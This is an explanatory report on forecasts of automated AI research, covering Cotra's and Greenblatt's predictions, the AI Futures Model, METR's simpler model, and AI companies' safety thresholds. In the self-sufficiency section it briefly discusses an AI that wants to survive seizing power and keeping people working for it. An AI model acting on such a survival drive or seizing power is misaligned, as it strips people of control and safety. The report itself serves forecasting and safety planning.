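In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March, that looked far too low. METR had since estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could already do this for tasks of about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The model had also solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

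She also suspected that the length of a task might soon stop mattering much. Few tasks need one worker for a year, because most large software projects consist of smaller pieces that different people can do. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the pieces. She doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

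Her forecast for automating AI research stayed at 10%. After the January post, other forecasters had told her it was a bit high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. The new evidence made it seem about right again. AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at the judgment and creativity that AI research also requires. But for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule out automation in the near future.

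In August she checked ten more predictions, about tasks such as playing video games and planning parties. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had scored perfectly at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though none seemed able to organise a wedding. She was still considering what this meant for her odds of automated AI research and the other extreme events. She didn't think she should raise those odds mechanically, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. By then she had switched from the 25% test to parity.

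The probability that something will happen by a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without it happening. If the original 10% had been spread evenly from mid-January to the end of December, about 4% would have remained by mid-August. Still giving 10% at that point would have meant believing that automation had become more than twice as likely in any given month. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure alone whether a forecaster has become more or less confident.

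### Greenblatt separates speed from replacement

In late 2025, Greenblatt gave forecasts for full automation of AI research and for a lower threshold, at which AI speeds up AI research as much as if a company's staff worked ten times faster. He thought AI might reach the lower threshold by doing nearly all research engineering and some other tasks.

| Greenblatt's forecast in late 2025 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
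|---|---|---|
| As much help as staff running ten times faster | January 2029 | January 2032 |
| Full automation of AI research | July 2030 | January 2034 |

Requiring full automation makes the date for a 50% chance two years later and the date for a 25% chance a year and a half later. Counted from the start of 2026, that lengthens the wait by only a third for a 50% chance and by half for a 25% chance. Cotra's claim of a doubling or tripling is therefore too strong for this change of definition, though the change matters proportionally more to people preparing for the earlier dates.

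Making staff ten times faster speeds up AI progress less than tenfold, because their computers don't get faster too. In the example from the section on economic growth, where labour starts with a third of the weight in research, ten times the labour raises research effort 1.7-fold if the compute limit is strong and 2.7-fold if it is weak. Greenblatt's lower threshold could therefore fall well short of the "manyfold" acceleration in Cotra's 2022 definition, even though the two sound similar.

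Greenblatt's forecasts have changed as much with his views about AI as with his definitions. At the start of 2025 he gave full automation about a 25% chance by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), because AI had improved steadily that year but without the large jump he had thought plausible. By spring 2026 he had raised it to about 26%.

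He made the second change because new models had repeatedly beaten his expectations and AI agents had completed software projects that would take people months or years. He ran some himself, and on two large projects the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. These were tasks where the AI could easily check its results and keep fixing its mistakes. On a difficult AI research task he tried, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. Most work at AI companies needs expensive experiments or good judgment, so he expected superb performance on easily checked software to give AI research only a moderate boost by itself.

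In the same update, Greenblatt gave AI research parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028. That is only four percentage points from the chance he gave his 5% threshold, although the two thresholds sound very different. His forecast changes much more when the definition includes the physical world. His median for research parity was early 2031, about five years away. His median for parity in the whole AI supply chain and in everything needed to win wars was late 2034, more than eight years away.

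### Why medians exaggerate the gap

Greenblatt warns against treating the difference between two medians as the expected time between the two events. His medians for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are around 3.5 years apart, but if research parity arrives before 2035, his median for the wait between the two is only about 1.75 years.

The discrepancy arises because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose research parity has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the step from there to top-expert-dominating AI has the same odds. The median for each step is one year. The chance that both are quick is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median for both together is 11 years. Subtracting the median for parity leaves ten years, even though the second step has a 60% chance of taking one year.

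Greenblatt adds that if research parity comes early, AI progress is probably fast, so the next step should be quicker as well. A forecaster's medians for the two events can therefore be several years apart, even if they expect the second to follow closely should the first come soon.

### Making "powerful AI" precise

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and has called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to turn this into something that could prove false. He took powerful AI to mean systems that could:

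- do all or virtually all of AI research, at least about as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI needn't do all of this everywhere at once, since there might not be enough computing power. But Greenblatt inferred there would be enough for a substantial part of American remote white-collar work, perhaps more than a quarter. He would consider the prediction clearly wrong if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. The ability to automate AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

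Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic hadn't attached a probability to its prediction, so he assumed it meant around 50%. His definition of powerful AI closely follows Anthropic's description, so they disagree mainly about the speed of progress.

To find earlier signs of whether Anthropic's prediction was on track, Greenblatt sketched a schedule that would fit it. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. AI would take over research engineering by December and all of AI research by February 2027, and powerful AI would arrive in March. On this schedule, defining transformative AI as the automation of AI research instead of as powerful AI would make it arrive only one month earlier.

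Estimates differ on whether progress has kept to the schedule. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put their average speed-up at about four times, which would place the company ahead of schedule. Greenblatt privately estimated that AI had made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive, which is closer to the schedule's figure for March. His main argument against the prediction has also weakened. METR's long-run trend had suggested that AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours in February.

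### AI that could survive without people

Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficient AI because people had begun to argue about whether AGI already existed. In a January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, she called AGI a vague term and proposed a milestone that would be harder to weaken. To reach it, AI would have to manage without people, keeping its power stations and computers working, mining materials, building new chips, and eventually inventing new technology as old resources ran out.

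The milestone is close to adequacy in AI production, and it requires deployment as well as ability. If people still maintained the power grid by hand, AI might fail without those people, even if it could have done the work with enough robots. Cotra sees the deployment requirement as an advantage because it exposes disagreements about how quickly industry would adopt AI. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of when they first could. She also cares about the milestone because an AI that wanted to survive couldn't kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, though it might seize power earlier and keep people working for it.

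Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. She debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never arrive.

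Much of the argument was about robots. Lee said that no robot hand comes close to a human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots also wear out sooner than human bodies, which can work for decades, and a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be useless for most jobs. He had watched delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't. Cotra replied that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so better AI might make existing machines far more useful, much as it did for self-driving cars.

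Cotra and Lee also differed over how many robots it would take. Cotra spoke of millions, not all of them necessarily humanoid, and Lee of 100 million to a billion cheap, durable humanoids. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, and none wore out, there would be a million in about seven years, 100 million in a little over 13 and a billion in nearly 17. Even Lee's higher figure is therefore compatible with a date well before his 50-year median, provided the doubling has started. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds current growth weak evidence for this, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Durability also matters, because keeping a million robots at work would take 52 million repairs or replacements a year if each lasted a week.

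Lee's stronger objection was about the last few tasks, because companies usually find it cheaper to buy a specialised robot that does most of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those remaining tasks are scattered across the world's mines, forests, crawl spaces and telephone poles. He thought a society run by AI, with people wearing cameras and earpieces to carry out its instructions, could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. But he thought it would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra found it plausible that it would need only thousands. She expected general-purpose robots to take over many of the odd jobs at once, as language models did with writing, conversation and programming.

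Lee also doubted that AI would know enough. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this work because demand for chips makes it profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee wasn't sure that routine labour was the bottleneck in chip production. If the bottleneck is instead experts whose knowledge nobody has written down, companies will have difficulty collecting the training data.

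Cotra's and Lee's medians are forty years apart, but they disagree less about intelligence. Cotra recalled that Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, and he didn't dispute this. If they had forecast only those abilities, their answers might have been fairly similar. Cotra could be right even if robots disappoint, because she also thinks superintelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepted that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some such route, but thought it might take decades to develop.

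Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next few years, and Lee would especially watch their cost and repairs. If there were still few humanoids, even after rapid progress in other robots, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation in the AI supply chain. She wants someone to estimate how many people it takes to keep today's AI systems running and to track how that number changes. She guesses it is now tens of millions.

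## Forecasting models that treat automated AI research as a step

Cotra and Greenblatt set most of their dates by judgment. Other forecasters build quantitative models that calculate dates for several milestones from assumptions about computing power, researchers and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. These models treat automated AI research as one step toward later milestones. Forecasters don't have to decide whether it counts as transformative AI, because the calculation already includes its effect on later dates.

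AI starts to shorten the time to a milestone long before it fully automates research. Suppose a milestone would take researchers eight years to reach without AI. If AI leaves their pace unchanged for the first four years' worth of progress, doubles it for the next two and quadruples it for the last two, the milestone arrives after 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 years. That is two and a half years sooner, though people may still be doing much of the research.

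Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE both treat automated AI research as a step in their forecasts. Their builders split AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) AI needs to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE predicts 2034.

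### Five milestones in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. They have largely stopped using the term AGI and forecast these milestones instead.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Do all of an AI company's coding as productively as its human coders could without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
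| Superhuman AI researcher | Also direct research as well as if every researcher there were as good as the best one, using another 1% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best experts at virtually all cognitive work |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive work |

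The "twice as much" is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's skill varies. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it. The model's test for top-expert-dominating AI is more practical. It is whether the AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, though not necessarily all at once.

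Of the five milestones, the superhuman AI researcher is the closest to full automation of AI research, but it is stricter than full automation. AI that matched a company's ordinary researchers could keep research going at its usual pace without them, but it would miss the milestone because it would fall short of the company's best researcher. None of the five milestones requires a robot or any change in the economy, so even superintelligence could arrive before AI counts as transformative by Davidson's test.

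The automated coder is a weaker milestone than its name suggests. The project also describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is Cotra's parity threshold applied to coding. A company could reach that point and still have good reason to keep its engineers.

### From coding time horizons to the first date

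METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the December version of the model, the forecasters chose a horizon they thought an automated coder would have and estimated the effective compute needed to reach it. The forecast date is when projected growth in chips, researchers and algorithms provides that much effective compute. As AI does more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, which makes the forecast date earlier.

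In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports this along with new estimates of the horizon's doubling time, 4 and 4.5 months. A threefold cut removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, which saves a little over six months if the doubling time is 4 months and about seven if it is 4.5. His median forecast for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier in the same update, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower threshold accounts for roughly a third of the change.

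He kept the same definition of an automated coder but changed his mind about which time horizon indicates one. That threshold is harder to check than the trend. METR can measure whether horizons double every four months, but nobody has seen an automated coder, so nobody knows what its horizon would be.

The effect of the threshold also depends heavily on the shape of the trend. The table below uses a much simpler calculation than the project's. It starts from the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assumes that a working year is 2,000 hours and that the first doubling takes four months.

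| Each later doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 22 | 24 |
| The same time | 30 | 36 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 41 | 54 |

In the top row, the trend passes every finite horizon within 40 months. The forecasters favour such a curve because they expect AI eventually to beat people at coding tasks of any length, and a steady exponential would never reach that point. If they are right, the choice between one year and three hardly matters, whereas in the bottom row it shifts the forecast by more than a year.

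### From automated coding to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, the supply of computers for experiments becomes the main limit on progress, and better coding helps less and less. Further acceleration has to come from what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from results. A company with better taste gets more progress from the same computers.

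The gap between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when the coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. After that, the AI's own taste determines how fast research progresses. Better taste produces AI with still better taste, while good ideas get harder to find.

Let *b* be the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when *b* is 0.7 and 45 months when it is 1.2. The project's older model from *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7. The new model's median is 1.2, so taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion in the typical simulation, but *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding shorten the doubling times in all simulations.

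Much of this depends on a guess about how quickly AI systems' research taste improves. Kokotajlo set this parameter to 3.0 and Lifland set it to 2.1. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that using his figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model would increase the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August he raised his figure to 2.3 because of an unpublished evaluation of AI systems' taste. Kokotajlo has limited trust in the model's date for the automated coder, and less in its estimates of the later gaps.

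### One forecast, several headline dates

Both forecasters adjust the model's results before publishing their own medians.

| Median | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, winter 2025–26 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, winter 2025–26 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

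The dates in the last row are approximate because they come from shifting the earlier dates by about a year and a half. In August the forecast dates for both milestones moved slightly earlier again. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was by then less than two and a half years away, which puts it before about March 2029.

Kokotajlo's forecast is about a year later for top-expert-dominating AI than for the automated coder. The difference is much larger in the model's unadjusted results with Lifland's settings, where the median for the automated coder was late 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put his own median for top-expert-dominating AI a year and a half earlier than the model's, so the model's must have been about mid-2036. The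 same simulations could therefore be reported as a forecast of late 2030 or of mid-2036, and the second date is more than twice as far from the start of 2026 as the first.

Lifland's adjustments close more than half of that gap. He moved the automated coder later, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He moved top-expert-dominating AI earlier because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could supply more computing power. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that his published two-and-a-half-year gap owes as much to his judgment as to the simulations. (Part of any gap between medians also comes from futures in which a step takes very long, as Greenblatt warned.)

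Which of two forecasters has the shorter timeline can depend on the milestone. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the automated coder a little sooner than Lifland did, but top-expert-dominating AI a little later.

News reports have mixed these dates up. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The project complained that some of them had compared the *most likely* year in his old forecast with a median from the new one, and that others had mistaken Lifland's settings, then the default on the model's website, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's AGI median did move later, but by less than the headlines implied, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

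The project's own history of these medians has a similar problem because it combines forecasts of different events. It charts Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts since 2018, including a median of 2050 from early 2020 and one of 2030 from that November. The first is for human-level machine intelligence, and the second is for the point of no return, which he argued could come well before other effects of AI. His November 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2021 entry is a forecast of transformative AI that he took from Karnofsky. Some of the movement in these lines therefore comes from changes in what was being forecast, and readers can't tell from the chart how much.

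In August 2026 the project changed what it forecasts again, and its dates now assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the project's notes implied that they allowed for regulation and other slowdowns. Under the new assumption, Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Someone who agreed with him but saw a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date would give 0.75 × 60% = 45%. That would move the median date from before January 2030 to after it.

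### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found it hard to understand and in February 2026 published one with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets it out in a few equations:

*S*′(*t*) = *R*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)^(1−β)

*R*(*t*) = [*L*(*t*) / (1 − *f*(*t*))]^α × *C*(*t*)^ζ

*f*(*t*) = σ(*v* × [ln(*C*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)) − ln *E*])

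| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's input |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, *S*′ | Efficiency of algorithms, and how fast it rises | growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| *R* | Research output | calculated |
| *L* | Human research labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *C* | Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| *f* | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
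| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to computing power | together 0.8–1, with labour's share 12–35% |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder | 0.3–1 |
| *E* | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | follows from the starting value of *f* |
| *v* | How fast automation rises with effective compute | 1/*v* is 1.5–4.2 |
| σ | The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | none |

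(The σ here has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution in the section on economic growth.)

The third equation converts effective compute, *C* × *S*, into *f*, the share of tasks that AI does. The second assumes that AI does these tasks so fast that people never wait for it and can spend all their time on the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour, as in Amdahl's law. The extra research output improves algorithms, which raises *f* again.

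Kwa ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. He gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 later in the text. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, having spent about 15 hours on the project.

The date depends most on two inputs, β and *v*. When algorithms become twice as efficient, keeping up the same growth rate takes 2^β times as much research output, which is 23% more at the bottom of Kwa's range and double at the top. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median date to 2034. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an e^(1/*v*)-fold increase in effective compute, which ranges from 4.5-fold to 67-fold across his values of *v*. The date stays before 2036 unless this factor exceeds about 37. Labour's share of research matters a lot in the economists' arguments about an explosion, but it barely changes the date here because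 labour and computing power both grow fast.

### What the step from 90% to 99% adds

By Amdahl's law, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies effective research labour by ten.

Research output rises far less than labour, because α is small. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so ten times the labour would multiply output by about 1.6 (10^0.21). At the extremes of his ranges, it would raise output by only 25% or slightly more than double it. The next table uses the middle values throughout and compares each level of automation with no automation, keeping people and computers fixed. Its last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), as it did at the start of 2026.

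| Tasks AI can do | Effective labour | Research output | Years after the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times | |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 times | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 4.3 times | 2.6 |

Each extra nine in the automation threshold, such as going from 90% to 99%, delays the forecast date by about two and a half years, and by somewhat more once growth in computing power slows. Kwa's headline date would have been around 2029 or 2030 with a 90% threshold, but a 100% threshold would have given no date because his curve approaches full automation without reaching it. He chose this curve to be conservative.

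The third column casts doubt on the causal reason for counting automated AI research. With the middle values, going from 37.5% automation at the start of 2026 to 99% multiplies research output by about 2.4, while growth in computing power from 2026 to 2029 multiplies it by about seven. In this model, most of the acceleration comes from buying computers, and near-complete automation is as much a sign of powerful AI as a cause of it. A forecaster who believes the model still has reason to track the automated share, but mainly as a measure of how capable AI has become.

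Kwa expects that by 2035 research output will be 300 to 3,000 times what it was, and algorithms will be at least 1,000 times more efficient. He calls this "clearly transformative AI". These gains may well lead to transformative AI, but he doesn't model the wider economy.

Kwa's model leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the fastest scenarios in the AI Futures Model. If taste improves as Kokotajlo expects, automation would contribute much more than these figures indicate. Kwa therefore uses his model to predict when AI research will be automated, but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

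### Where the modellers disagree

Kwa mainly criticized the AI Futures Model's use of time horizons. He found that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could measure time horizons well enough to settle the parameter's value, and suggested using more direct evidence, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

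The AI Futures Project has since accepted much of this criticism. In August it called the weaknesses of the horizon method "huge" and conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways of estimating the first date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on the coding speed-up, and gave the most weight to the speed-up.

The simple version of the speed-up method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so that no help from AI counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up at the automated coder milestone. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. In the full model, the required speed-up is 32-fold, which would add only about three and a half months, so the forecast is much less sensitive to this threshold than it was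 to the old one on a slow trend.

The weak point has moved to the starting value, which varies a great deal between sources.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR trial that probably underestimates it | spring 2030 |
| 1.7 times | Greenblatt's estimate for research labour as a whole | August 2028 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
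| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey in April | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. The forecasters adjust the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

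All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people guessed the inputs for each method, including what revenue or speed-up an automated coder would imply. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple speed-up model's results before he chose his inputs for it.

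Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results hold up when the model is simplified considerably. The agreement between his model and that one is weak evidence, though, because he took many of his inputs from other forecasting models, and his projection of computing power after 2030 roughly copies theirs. He would like to test his model on earlier years but thinks this probably can't be done, since AI automated very little research before 2025. He also argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Many sceptics expect it to stall, with growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030 and no new technique to make up for it.

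The two sides still differ over whether automation is ever complete. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a curve that would level off at 105% if it weren't capped at 100%, so AI can do every task once the curve has covered about 95% of its rise. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The forecasters answer that a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important tasks that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. They are probably right that AI will eventually do all coding tasks, but the 105% is still a guess, and it determines when human coders become unnecessary in the model.

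Kwa and Lifland also disagree about computing power. Kwa's formula allows unlimited progress if computing power is unlimited, even with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland told him that this was implausible and that the AI Futures Model avoids such a formula for that reason. Kwa replied that unlimited computing power might well produce superintelligence within weeks, and that the balance between labour and computing power changes too little over the period for the choice of formula to matter much.

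The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model did. The forecasters attribute most of that change to better modelling of how automation speeds up research, rather than to new evidence about AI. Until August, the new model left out the time it takes to retrain AI systems before better algorithms become useful, the kind of delay that Ord emphasises. Adding it made the fastest routes to superintelligence less likely. A revision of three to five years is much larger than the one-year gap between Kokotajlo's milestones.

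One reader of the August update raised a more basic objection to using speed-ups. Multiplying the work of human coders produces nothing when there are no coders, so the forecasters need evidence of AI working without them. The objection is sound, though the automated coder milestone, like Cotra's parity, requires less of AI than the objection implies. At a 20-fold speed-up, humans alone work at 5% of the combined pace, so AI alone would only have to exceed that, but the speed-up doesn't guarantee that it would. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested looking for evidence in small companies that have successfully shipped software, by recording how much coding experience their employees had.

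## AI companies set thresholds and declare them met

Forecasting models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. These companies have also written their own definitions of automated AI research. Some are in safety policies, which commit a company to adding safeguards once its models become capable enough. Others are goals or published measurements. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached one of its goals. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its AI research, but also that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. All three claims can be true because they are about different things.

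### What the safety policies count

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards for a model on what the model can do. An early version had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could cross in two ways. It could be able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is the combined growth from more computing power and better algorithms.

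In March 2025, Anthropic set separate thresholds, with separate safeguards, for AI that can do junior researchers' work and AI that speeds up research progress. Crossing the acceleration threshold would require security that could stop states from stealing the model, whereas the company's existing ASL-3 standard was meant for thieves without state backing. Separating the thresholds made sense because AI could take over every junior job without speeding up progress much, if senior researchers' decisions or the supply of computers were the bottleneck, and it could double the pace while junior researchers remained useful.

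Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, the new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

Anthropic's later assessments are somewhat more specific. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 quantifies the acceleration the company looks for as a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", meaning that AI enables two years of progress in one and the faster pace lasts more than a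 short time.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the help they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. High requires stronger security. OpenAI committed to halting further development at Critical until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

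Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level once it has substantially sped up AI development, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Either level calls for tighter security and a safety review that also covers large-scale use inside the company.

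| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026 assessments) | Substitutes for its research scientists and engineers | Sustained doubling because of AI |
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | Superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost | For example, twice the 2020–2024 pace |

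If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would cross the speed thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not OpenAI's. The comparison periods also differ, so OpenAI's threshold would be even harder to reach for a company that was already speeding up in 2024. None of the thresholds depends on the wider economy, so a company could cross all of them while world output grew at its usual rate.

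The companies chose these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, which is the same reason a planner would watch automated AI research. The thresholds are less useful as definitions of transformative AI. In Cotra's example, a doubled pace would still leave a five-year wait for a scientist AI. Anthropic also chose AI research partly for convenience. METR observes that the company acknowledges that automating many kinds of research could be dangerous, and uses AI research as an early proxy because it understands that field best.

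### What happens when a company restricts a model

OpenAI has published data on what happened after one of its models came close to a threshold, though the threshold was for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then required its researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the company's reinforcement-learning work fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models in the same category of work rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

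The restriction slowed work on the most dangerous model. But if a company crosses a threshold for AI research and responds the same way, much of its research may move to slightly weaker models, which could still help build the next one. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power that new controls free up.

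### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman set the goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It didn't specify the success rate required, so outsiders can't tell what result would have counted as missing the goal.

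The company's data do show a rapid change in how its researchers work. Until June 2026, agents across its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the figure has since risen to the 5.7 mentioned earlier. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of them a day at the prices outside customers pay, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days.

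None of this shows how many people the agents could replace. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to them. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a good idea.

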